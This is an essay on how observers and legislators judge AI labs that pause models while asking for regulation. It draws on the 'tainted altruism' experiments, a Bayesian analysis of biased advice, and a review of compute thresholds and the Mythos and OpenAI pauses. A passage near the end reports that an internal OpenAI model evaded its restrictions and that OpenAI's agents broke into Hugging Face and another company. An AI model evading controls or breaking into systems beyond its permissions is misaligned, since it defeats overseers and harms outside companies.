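Dan Pallotta's company raised more than $305 million in nine years for causes such as AIDS research. It ran for profit, and he earned nearly $400,000 a year. When the public found out, the criticism was so severe that the company soon collapsed. By his account, donations from one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, used this case to introduce four experiments on how people judge someone who does good and also benefits from it. In the first, 162 adults read about a man who volunteered for several hours a week at a woman's workplace to win her affection. One group read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and another that she worked at a coffee shop. The shelter group rated the man's morality at 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the coffee shop group rated it at 5.62. A third group read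 both stories and rated the two men's morality about the same (5.11 and 5.33), while recognizing that the shelter work did more good.

This distaste can also change decisions. In the second experiment, 93 people imagined hiring a promoter to run a fundraising drive. One promoter charged a flat $10,000. The other kept a sum equal to 5 percent of what he raised for them, and would often raise more money even after his fee. Those who imagined running a charity gave up an average of about $173,000 in donations before they would switch to the promoter who took a percentage, while those who imagined running a corporation gave up only about $59,000.

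Newman and Cain think the explanation is what people compare each act with. When a businessman gives to charity to attract customers, people compare him with someone who gives for purely unselfish reasons, and he falls short. When he buys advertising, they don't think about the fact that he could have given the money away. In the third experiment, 145 people read about a shop owner who wanted more business and spent millions on either charity or advertising. Participants who read only this rated the charitable owner lower, 5.70 against 6.34. Others also read a sentence reminding them of the other way he could have spent the money, and they rated the charitable owner higher, 6.53 against 5.49.

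The fourth experiment is the closest to the case of an AI lab, because it was about a real company. In 2006 the clothing company Gap had promised to give half of its profits on certain products to the fight against HIV/AIDS and malaria. The experiment divided 206 people into four groups and asked each to rate the company's morality:

- People who read nothing about the campaign gave Gap 5.86.
- People who read about the donation gave it 7.12.
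- People who also read that Gap kept the other half of the profits gave it 5.93.
- People who read all of this, and then a reminder that Gap didn't have to donate anything, gave it 6.91.

The sentence about profit removed almost all the moral credit Gap had earned by donating. It also lowered the third group's score to 5.16 on a combined measure of liking the company, trusting it and wanting to buy from it. People who had never read about the campaign scored 5.74, but the statistical test compared the third group with the other three groups together, not with those people alone.

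If people judge a lab in the same way, its pause resembles the donation and a law that restrains its competitors resembles the profit. Demanding the law would then remind people of the profit, and the lab could lose most of the credit for pausing, even among readers who thought that sincere and self-interested labs were equally likely to demand rules. A lab might limit the damage by pointing out that nobody made it pause. Newman told the Association for Psychological Science, in *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain*, that the effect "can be framed away". Pointing this out would only work for a lab that had really given something up, so it wouldn't have helped Altman in 2023. It also wouldn't persuade someone who suspects that the lab would have delayed the training run anyway.

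Gap differs from an AI lab in two important ways. Gap kept half of the profits, but nobody knows whether a lab would gain from a law that Congress hasn't written. The participants were also judging whether Gap was a good company, not whether it was telling the truth about malaria, and a reader might think less of a lab while still believing its warning.

A legislator is in much the same position as the people who imagined that they ran a charity. She might turn down a useful law because it would enrich the company that proposed it. But legislators and rival labs, unlike someone who reads a single headline about one lab, often see several companies' behaviour at once. The third group in the first experiment had a similar comparison and did not penalize the man at the shelter. A rival that kept training might therefore find it harder to look down on the lab that stopped.

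The statistical evidence is decent but not overwhelming. All the participants came from one university's online pool. In the third experiment, when there was no reminder, the difference between charity and advertising had a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The reversal that the reminder produced was much clearer.

### Does it help to admit the benefit?

A lab that expects people to notice how it would gain from a rule could acknowledge the gain first. In *When Is Honesty the Best Policy* (2003), Mark Forehand of the University of Washington and Sonya Grier of Stanford tested this approach with companies that support good causes. They varied how obvious the benefit to the company was and what motive the company gave. People thought worst of the company when the benefit was obvious and it claimed that it only wanted to serve the public. Acknowledging the benefit could prevent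 people's scepticism from harming the company.

*The Perception of Deception*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the participants were 160 students at a West Coast university. Grier told the magazine that "the perception of deception" made people sceptical, not the good works themselves. Coppock (2003), in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, concluded that a company that benefits from social responsibility may do best to say so openly.

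Forehand and Grier's result concerns people who already have the company's benefit in mind. In the Gap experiment, people thought less of the company after reading about its profit, and the highest ratings came from people who had read nothing about profit. Both results can be true, because a company may harm itself by mentioning a benefit nobody is thinking about, yet do worse by denying the benefit than by admitting it when everybody already has it in mind.

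AI labs are in the second position. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead, as Olson reported. A lab that demands a licensing law and says only that it wants to protect humanity is therefore doing what the students liked least. It might do better to say that the law would also disadvantage its competitors and explain why it thinks the law is worth passing anyway.

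The students' reaction was also strongest when they thought about the company's reasons before rating it. News stories about a lab's announcement often begin with the lab's motives, so the effect could be larger for a lab than for a company that sponsors a charity run.

Altman partly followed this advice in 2023, when he warned Senator Welch about the burden on smaller companies. The warning did not prevent later accusations, though many of his critics may never have heard it. An admission like this is probably more useful to a legislator than to the general public, because a legislator can act on it by asking for an exemption or a cheaper application for small firms. A rival has little reason to be won over and could quote the admission in its own lobbying.

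### When should a legislator believe someone with a stake?

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) gave people an argument about how much power the courts should have and attributed it to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal convinced hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites this as an example of people trusting a speaker more when he has nothing to gain.

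A lab that pauses and asks for nothing seems to be acting against its own interests, like the criminal who wants strong courts. That comparison is less helpful once the lab demands binding rules, because a criminal plainly loses from stricter courts, while a lab could lose or gain from a licensing law. The lab may then look more like a locksmith who wants the city to require better locks, since he could be right about burglary but would also sell more locks.

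The political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) asked how a rational decision maker should use advice from people whose knowledge and advice are imperfect. He concluded that consulting a biased adviser can make sense, even if a neutral one costs no more.

In another invented example, a legislator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is dangerous enough to justify a licensing law, and she will vote for one only if her estimate reaches 60 percent. A neutral expert, who is right 80 percent of the time, tells her the danger is that serious. Her estimate rises to 50 percent, and she still votes no. Nothing the expert could say would change her vote, so she has no practical reason to ask.

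She also knows a developer that hates regulation. It would ask for a licensing law 40 percent of the time if the danger were serious, and only 5 percent of the time if it weren't. If this developer asks for the law, the evidence favours danger by 8 to 1:

20/80 × 0.40/0.05 = 2/1

Her estimate rises to 67 percent, and she votes for the law. She was inclined against regulation and did well to consult someone who shared that inclination. Calvert showed that preferring such sources is rational under some reasonable conditions, though psychologists, who call it selective exposure, often treat it as a failing.

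Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied his idea to foreign policy. She argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader about the harm a proposal would do in a way that neutral advice can't. This is especially valuable to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

Now suppose the request comes from a developer that would profit from the licensing law. It would ask for the law 95 percent of the time if the danger were serious, and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. The legislator's estimate rises only from 20 to 28 percent. She should not dismiss the request, because even this developer is more likely to make it when the danger is real. But she would learn far more if the developer advised her not to pass the law, since her estimate would then fall to 3 percent.

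By this reasoning, if Meta had asked for licensing in 2023, its request would have been better evidence of danger than OpenAI's was, because Meta was giving away its models' weights and had a lot to lose from licensing. Similarly, a legislator learns little when a rival that would need a licence objects to a lab's licensing proposal, since it would probably object either way. She learns more if the rival supports the proposal. She also learns little when a lab that has called for regulation for years does so again, even if it has been right the whole time.

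Calvert's argument depends on the legislator knowing which way her adviser leans, and people often disagree about which way an AI lab leans. A licensing requirement could delay the leading lab by months and put a small competitor out of business. Unless the legislator knows which effect matters more to the lab, she can't tell whether its request for rules is surprising.

Advisers also know that people are judging them. Pavesi and Scotti (2017) consider a politician who hires a specialist without knowing whether she favours an industry. If a biased specialist gives honest advice, the politician makes a better decision today. But her advice doesn't reveal her bias, which he needs to know about when deciding whether to consult her again.

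A lab that wanted protection from competitors could exploit the trust that narrow requests win by asking for independent testing this year and a licensing law two years later. In the first example, a narrow request raised the chance of sincerity to 84 percent because self-interested labs made one only a tenth of the time. If they made them as often as sincere labs do, the chance would stay at 63 percent, where it stood before the request.

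Sincere labs might adapt too, and some would stop demanding binding rules to avoid looking greedy. More of the remaining demands would then come from labs that didn't mind the suspicion. Readers would be right to distrust those demands more, and their distrust would discourage still more sincere labs from making them. The suspicion, exaggerated at first, could become accurate.

### What would a poll have to ask?

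A poll can show how people interpret a lab's motives, but its questions have to distinguish the pause from the demand for rules. Answers to a general question about trust in AI companies mostly reflect opinions formed before any lab paused. When asked why AI companies want regulation, people may be thinking of lobbying by companies that never paused.

It would be better to run an experiment inside the survey, with each person randomly given one of three short news reports about the same lab. In the first, the lab pauses a training run and asks for nothing. In the second, it announces the same pause and also asks for a licensing law. In the third, it asks for the law but keeps training, which would show whether a pause makes the demand more believable. Everyone would answer the same question, such as "What do you think was the company's main reason for doing this?" The possible answers should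 include safety, an advantage over competitors, and an option for people who, like Baker, think a lab can both want safety and profit from it.

Aponderable difference in suspicion would take fewer participants to detect than a small one. If the demand raised the share of people who suspect a commercial motive from 40 to 55 percent, a pollster would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the share rose only to 45 percent, she would need about 1,500 in each group. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 people, split into three groups, could therefore miss a 5-point rise.

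## Which rules would burden rivals, and which would burden the lab itself?

Whether a law would protect a lab's market depends on how much each developer would pay to comply and how long the law would delay each of them. A poll can measure how many people suspect the lab of protecting its market, but not whether the law would have that effect. Some binding rules would burden the leading lab more than any developer behind it.

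Rules that cost every company the same amount burden small companies most. Suppose, using invented figures, that the checks on a new model cost $10 million. They would add 10 percent to the training budget of a challenger that spends $100 million, but only 0.2 percent to that of a leader that spends $5 billion.

A delay costs a large company more money because it has more computers and sales on hold, but a small company may lose its chance to catch up.

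| Rule | Who must comply | How the cost changes with size | Follower's distance from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory independent testing | Developers above a size limit | Mostly fixed for each model | Same, unless testers are scarce |
| Licensing | Anyone who trains or releases a covered model | Fixed paperwork, plus a delay that costs large companies more | Grows if the follower waits longer for approval |
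| Compute threshold used as a cap | Developers near the limit, so usually the leader | Grows with size | Shrinks |
| Industry-wide freeze | Everyone | Grows with size, but small companies may run out of money | Same while the freeze lasts |
| Waiting period after a model advances the frontier | The leader, or whoever overtakes it | Grows with how much the new model would speed up research | Shrinks |

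### Testing and licensing

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal AI bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would apply to companies that had trained the most powerful models and earned more than $500 million a year. These companies would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems.

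Most of this cost is fixed. Checking whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes about the same amount of work whether the developer spent $100 million on training or $5 billion. The draft's fines are also flat, at up to $1 million a day for each violation. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, which is 73 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.7 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that Anthropic's proposal of the same month tied penalties to a company's worldwide revenue. A small company would therefore pay less under that proposal.

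A law requiring such checks would add the least burden for labs that already pay for them. Anthropic describes California's SB 53 as formalizing transparency practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow", which suggests the law added little to its own costs. The federal office that would oversee the audits already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so those three would start with some idea of what it expects.

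Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this the classic strategy of raising rivals' costs, in which a voluntary constraint becomes a competitive advantage once the state imposes it on everyone. But such a law would give Anthropic an advantage only over rivals that would have to pay more than it does or that have much less money, which could include a small challenger but not OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic spends $10 million on evaluators and OpenAI spends nothing, a law that makes OpenAI spend the same just removes Anthropic's $10 million disadvantage. A small challenger would also suffer if the few qualified evaluators were already busy at the big labs.

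Licensing also lets a regulator refuse permission. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme for AI based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs. Any developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first apply for permission to train. It would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's capabilities will develop, and show that agreed safety and security measures are in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. The developer could release the model only after it ran the experiments and the regulator checked the results.

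A company with a large legal and safety staff would find it easier to get a licence than a company applying for the first time. But the leader would also have to help invent experiments for capabilities that no regulator has seen before. A follower that reached the same capabilities six months later could probably reuse many of those experiments, and the regulator would know what to look for. Licensing might therefore favour the leader less than its paperwork alone would.

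Waiting for approval is harder on a company with nothing else to sell, and lawmakers can lengthen the wait. *Certified Safe* notes that a 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad. A startup that could survive a 60-day wait might not survive 180 days. *Certified Safe* recommends research into reducing the burden before any government adopts its scheme.

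The burden on the leading lab depends mostly on how easily the government can stop a model. This would be difficult under a draft bill that Anthropic gave to some members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. The judge could do so only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

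Anthropic's draft bill would at least let a judge halt a lab's internal use of a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi calls this a big improvement, but he objects that the lab would choose the evaluator the government would probably rely on for information. He thinks Anthropic was putting its business interests first. If so, it was more interested in avoiding interference than in stopping competitors, because the bill's high standard of proof would protect rivals' models too.

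### What would a delay do to a follower?

David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He told NPR in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market.

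Here is an invented example of a follower in that position. The leader finishes a model, A, on day 0, and the follower finishes an equally good one on day 180. Each lab then needs another 180 days to build a better model, B. Suppose a rule takes effect on day 0, and that a lab makes no progress towards B while it waits. (The 75 days below are the middle of the 60 to 90 that Amodei proposed.)

- **No rule:** the leader finishes B on day 180 and the follower on day 360, so the follower is 180 days behind.
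- **A 75-day freeze on everyone:** the follower doesn't finish A until day 255. The leader finishes B on day 255 and the follower on day 435, so the gap is still 180 days.
- **A 75-day wait for everyone, starting when each lab finishes A:** the leader finishes B on day 255 and the follower on day 435, so the gap is again 180 days. But the follower finishes A on day 180, as it would have without a rule.
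- **A 75-day wait for the leader only:** the leader finishes B on day 255 and the follower on day 360, which cuts the gap to 105 days.

The freeze and the wait that applies to every lab leave the same gap, but they affect customers differently. During the freeze, the follower can't work on A, so the leader always has the better model. Under the wait, each lab pauses only after finishing A, so the follower keeps working while the leader waits. Customers can then choose between two equally good models from day 180 to day 255, a choice they wouldn't have without a rule.

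In this example the freeze doesn't widen the gap. Bellamy's complaint is strongest if his institute would have been catching up without the freeze. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told NPR that companies locked out of a market can only sell themselves to the incumbent or close. Even if every lab lost the same number of days, a follower with six months of cash could fail in a freeze that a richer company would survive.

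A freeze that stopped labs only from building anything better than A would burden followers much less, because after 180 days the follower would have a model as good as the leader's. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told NPR that a blanket slowdown arranged privately among the labs would lock in the advantage of those with the most computing power, capital and distribution. He could still object to this freeze, because a follower with an equally good model may have far fewer customers.

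If the leader-only wait applied to every new frontier model, the gap in the example would fall to 105 days for B and 30 days for the model after that. The follower would then finish the next model first and have to wait itself. A leader that wanted to protect its market would therefore be unwise to ask for such a rule.

But the example exaggerates how much the leader loses. Amodei's proposed waiting period only stops a lab from using its newest model to improve later ones, so researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make them 25 percent faster. In 75 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 60 days with the new one. The leader loses only 15 days, and the follower is still 165 days behind. The leader loses more time if the new model speeds up research by more.

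The effect also depends on what "frontier" means. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to each model that advances the frontier, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If a law used the same trigger and "frontier" meant the best model anywhere, usually only the leader would wait. If it meant each company's own best model, every company would wait and the gaps between them would stay the same. A legislator who worries that the law would protect the leader from competition should insist on the first definition, though it would let followers use models as powerful as the leader's for AI research without waiting.

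In the essay that WPXI covered, Amodei wrote that American labs are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Congress could bind only American labs, all of them would lose ground to their Chinese competitors. According to Hot Air, the plan is to put the American labs on an equal footing and then push non-Western models out of the market. The waiting period wouldn't push those models out, but Amodei's other requests might. He has also asked for strong controls on chips and a crackdown on Chinese companies that allegedly misuse American models, which would burden Chinese rivals directly. Someone who suspects a lab of protecting its market has better reason to examine those measures than the waiting period.

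### What would a cap on computation do?

A cap on training computation would also bind the leader first. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, a lab that had already reached it could improve its models only by using computation more efficiently, while a follower at 10^26 could still use ten times as much.

A government could undo this effect by giving each company its own limit. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose that companies receive tradable allowances for the computation they use to run AI models, as some governments do for pollution. An efficient small company could then sell the allowances it didn't need. They describe a common way to hand out pollution allowances, called grandfathering, which bases them on past use:

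allowance = scaling factor × past use

The same formula could apply to training. With a scaling factor of 0.9, a lab that had used 10^27 FLOP would get allowances for 9 × 10^26, and one that had used 10^26 would get allowances for 9 × 10^25. The leader would keep its tenfold advantage, and a new company with no past use would have to buy allowances from its competitors. Bornstein and Bedi note that most existing systems instead set a standard for how efficiently companies should produce their output, which rewards efficiency more.

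According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei would rather have an agency block models that are too capable for their safeguards than have it set a cap. Such a rule could also bind the leading lab first, since its models usually reach a new level of capability before anyone else's.

### Whom do current laws cover?

Governments more often use a compute threshold to decide which developers must follow other rules. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, however little the company earns. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk.

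California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315.

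Congress has not replaced any of these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that Trahan wanted the leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to keep state rules that protect people better than the bill does. As introduced in July, the Act would require developers of frontier models to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to outside review. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), companies that only use other companies' AI tools would have the lightest duties.

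By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold, and there are surely more now. Fewer companies are involved, because some had trained several of the models. Hot Air lists six American companies at the frontier: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

A rough calculation shows how much money it takes to cross these lines. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours:

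10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million hours, or about $140 million

The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, so reaching it would cost about $14 million. Neither figure includes staff, data or failed experiments. A startup with $100 million to spend on computing could easily cross the EU's threshold while staying below those in California and New York.

This is why some critics object to the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Anthropic's sample legislation. One of them, whose post Hot Air reprinted, says that today's frontier models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, so the definition would include models trained with 1 percent as much. The frontier figure seems about right, since Bornstein and Bedi wrote in January that training runs were rapidly approaching it. But the objection leaves out half of the test Anthropic proposed in June. Under Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the rules apply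 to a developer only if its annual AI revenue also exceeds $500 million or its yearly budget for AI research and development is above $1 billion, so the startup with $100 million would be exempt.

### Whom do the exemptions help?

Size exemptions mostly answer the complaint that rules would crush startups. Most startups never train a large model. A startup that adapts an existing model to help dentists write their notes is far below every compute threshold, and its revenue is probably far below $500 million.

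Exemptions do less for a well-funded challenger, which is more likely to take customers from the leading labs. For example, a company might have raised $3 billion, spend $1.2 billion a year on research, and have just trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but have no sales. The EU AI Act would cover it. California would require reports but not the plan for catastrophic risks, because the company has no revenue. Anthropic's proposal would cover it fully, because the company spends so much on research.

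A company with no revenue can build a model just as dangerous as one built by a company with a lot of revenue. Exempting the challenger, as California's approach would, might appeal to someone worried about a moat, but it would leave a gap in the law. The fixed cost of checks probably wouldn't keep the challenger out of the market. At $10 million, the checks would take 0.8 percent of its research budget, about four times the leader's share in the first illustration. A licence that arrived six months late would be a greater threat, because investors would be expecting a product.

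Exemptions also do little for large open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU's compute threshold, and Meta earns far too much to qualify for a revenue-based exemption. If a regulator finds that a closed model is dangerous, the developer can switch it off, block certain requests or ban a user. An open-weight developer like Meta has more difficulty, because nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

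In July, Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei wants every model, open or closed, to go through mandatory safety testing before release. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, but said it is difficult to add guardrails to them or monitor how people use them.

Two equally capable models could therefore get different results on the same test. Suppose each can explain how to make a dangerous virus. The closed developer passes because its misuse classifiers block the question. The open developer uses the same classifiers but fails because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. The rule applies equally to both companies but keeps only the open model off the market. That benefits closed labs such as Anthropic, even though a real difference in danger may justify the rule.

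A waiting period would also be awkward for an open developer. If the developer published a new frontier model immediately, the law might bar it from using the model for AI research while anyone abroad could do so. For the waiting period to be effective, the law would have to delay publication too.

Legislators could exempt open models from such rules, but thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let people publish any open model, whatever it can do, and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. He is right if open models become capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. Until then, an exemption might do little harm, and a good test would let weaker open models through without one.

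### Can the threshold rise?

A fixed compute threshold covers more companies each year because computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation halved, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million instead of $140 million, and the startup with $100 million could afford one. Lawmakers can raise the threshold, but *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows a hundredfold, from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, in a little over three years.

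One solution is to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26 FLOP, and it would rise to 10^27 when someone reached 10^28. A startup that stayed well behind the leaders would remain exempt, however cheap computation became.

Revenue limits can rise too. Anthropic once suggested about $100 million in annual revenue as a possible cutoff, invited startups to comment, and said lawmakers should review such thresholds periodically. Its 2026 proposal used $500 million and added the compute test, so a company with $300 million in revenue and a modest research budget would now be exempt.

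But a dangerous model trained with 10^26 FLOP does not become safer when someone else trains a bigger one. Better methods may let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computation, and the threshold should then fall. Anthropic acknowledges this in its 2026 proposal and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Cravath, a law firm, also warns that more efficient training could make FLOP thresholds obsolete.

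A capability threshold would match the danger better than a compute threshold, but a startup can calculate how many FLOP it will use before training, while it can only guess what the finished model will be able to do. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty with a cheap initial test, so that only developers whose models showed dangerous abilities had to pay for the full checks.

Whoever adjusts the threshold could also abuse that power. thezvi wrote that the FRONTIER Act's full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. The first analysis of the bill he saw conceded that it wouldn't kill open source, but still called it awful because a regulator could move the thresholds. Congress could let an agency raise a threshold by itself but require a new vote to lower it. That would reassure startups, but the agency couldn't act quickly if someone found a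 way to train a dangerous model for a few million dollars.

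## Were pauses without a call for binding rules spared the moat reading?

A lab that pauses without calling for binding rules can still be accused of protecting its market. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model from the public without asking for a binding rule, and within three days critics were accusing it of regulatory capture. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed from July to September seem to have drawn few accusations of that kind. But failures of security or control prompted all of those pauses, which gave critics something else to criticize.

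Reactions from the first 14 days are the best evidence of how people read a pause, because later reactions also reflect what the company did next.

### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found a flaw that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including its competitors Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them.

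Anthropic paused only the general release. Participants could use Mythos Preview, at first with up to $100 million in free credits and later for a fee. The public waited nine weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Amodei counts a longer delay, writing on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", Tech Trenches reported.

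Anthropic did not call for a law in April. It invited other AI companies to help set standards for the industry, suggested that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects, and offered to help governments assess the risks. It also wrote that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI, but proposed no rule to secure that lead.

Anthropic's announcement didn't call for binding rules, but David Sacks and other critics still accused the company of "regulatory capture", as *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision.’* (Small, 2026) reported on 10 April. Small explained the phrase as using safety warnings for marketing, which is a different charge from seeking rules that stop competitors from selling their products. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in October 2025, when it was supporting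 state AI laws, so he may have been judging the company's record more than its announcement. If so, a lab known for requesting rules can't escape the suspicion by leaving the request out once.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, described how Anthropic could protect its market without regulation. In *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, published the following week, he argued that withholding Mythos made it harder for competitors to copy the model by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Anthropic had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Thompson also thought Anthropic was short of computing power and would have struggled to serve Mythos to everyone.

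His version of the moat reading is more plausible than Sacks's, because Anthropic would benefit immediately and would not need Congress to act. But the restriction that kept the model from competitors also kept it from hackers, so the benefit doesn't show which group Anthropic meant to keep out.

More of the critics thought that Anthropic was exaggerating. Perry Metzger, chairman of the policy group Alliance for the Future, told reporters that the hype had "spread like wildfire". Yann LeCun, who had by then left Meta, wrote on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". According to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*, he was responding to a claim by the security company Aisle that smaller and cheaper models could reproduce much of Mythos's analysis. In 2023 LeCun had accused Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture, which is a harsher charge than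 self-delusion because someone who is deluded believes his own warning.

Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* collected similar doubts. The researcher Philo Groves pointed out that Mythos's attack on the Firefox browser required common security features to be off. Hugging Face's chief executive reported a test of small open-weight models on the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. That test is less damaging than it sounds, because recognizing a flaw that someone has already located is easier than finding it in a large program.

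Officials took the warning more seriously. Within days the White House had several agencies assessing how powerful AI was becoming, according to The Hill's *Anthropic's Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026). Dean Ball, who co-wrote the administration's AI plan, said the administration had not been prepared. On 15 April, Albergotti's *Anthropic's Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* (2026) described Mythos and a cybersecurity model that OpenAI had produced by then as a step up in capability. Three days after the 14-day window closed, the Bloomberg Government editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised Anthropic for a "public-spirited process".

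The government's reaction makes it harder to call this a pause without a demand. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* said the announcement pushed the administration into "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". A suspicious reader could argue that a company that describes a danger so vividly doesn't need to ask for regulation. Anthropic could reply that it could not honestly explain the delay without describing the danger.

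Some of the early critics softened. In April, the weekly summary of Thompson's newsletter, Stratechery, said there were "reasons to be skeptical" of Anthropic's claim. After trying Fable 5 in June, he wrote in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that he could accept that the cautious release was justified. Others came to object to the restriction's effect, whatever its motive. The Stimson Center, a think tank, argued in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* that focusing on keeping AI away from bad actors also gives a few Silicon Valley companies more power over it.

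### OpenAI's pauses in the summer

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that it had stopped its staff from using an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had evaded restrictions that earlier models had worked within. OpenAI added monitoring and restored limited access several weeks before the disclosure, but it did not say how long the pause had lasted. It asked nothing of rivals or governments, but hoped the rest of the field could learn from its experience.

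Hardly anyone seems to have commented on that pause. The next day OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and another company, which was much bigger news.

The break-in led OpenAI to stop reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold then, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Many tasks involving its upcoming model, Astra, also had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

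The August post contained no request to competitors or governments, but Altman had been making one in person. Axios reported that he had told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. He also said that OpenAI had helped word a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies urged Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI down. Anyone who had followed Altman that summer would therefore have seen both a pause and a demand.

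Neither kind of reader seems to have accused OpenAI of protecting its market. The day after the announcement, Axios headlined its story *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), as if OpenAI had lost its nerve in a contest. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing meant giving labs "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they had to. Axios doubted that market pressure would let OpenAI or Anthropic take that time, and noted that several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left. Suspecting that OpenAI would not be careful for long enough is almost the opposite of suspecting that it was using caution to hold others back.

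On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) covered an argument between Sacks and Anthropic's Amodei over whether AI needed a regulator. Sacks called such a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and warned of long queues for AI models. This suggests that he objected to requests for a regulator more than to pauses, but the evidence is weak because the argument had probably started before OpenAI published its post.

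### Anthropic's pauses at the end of August

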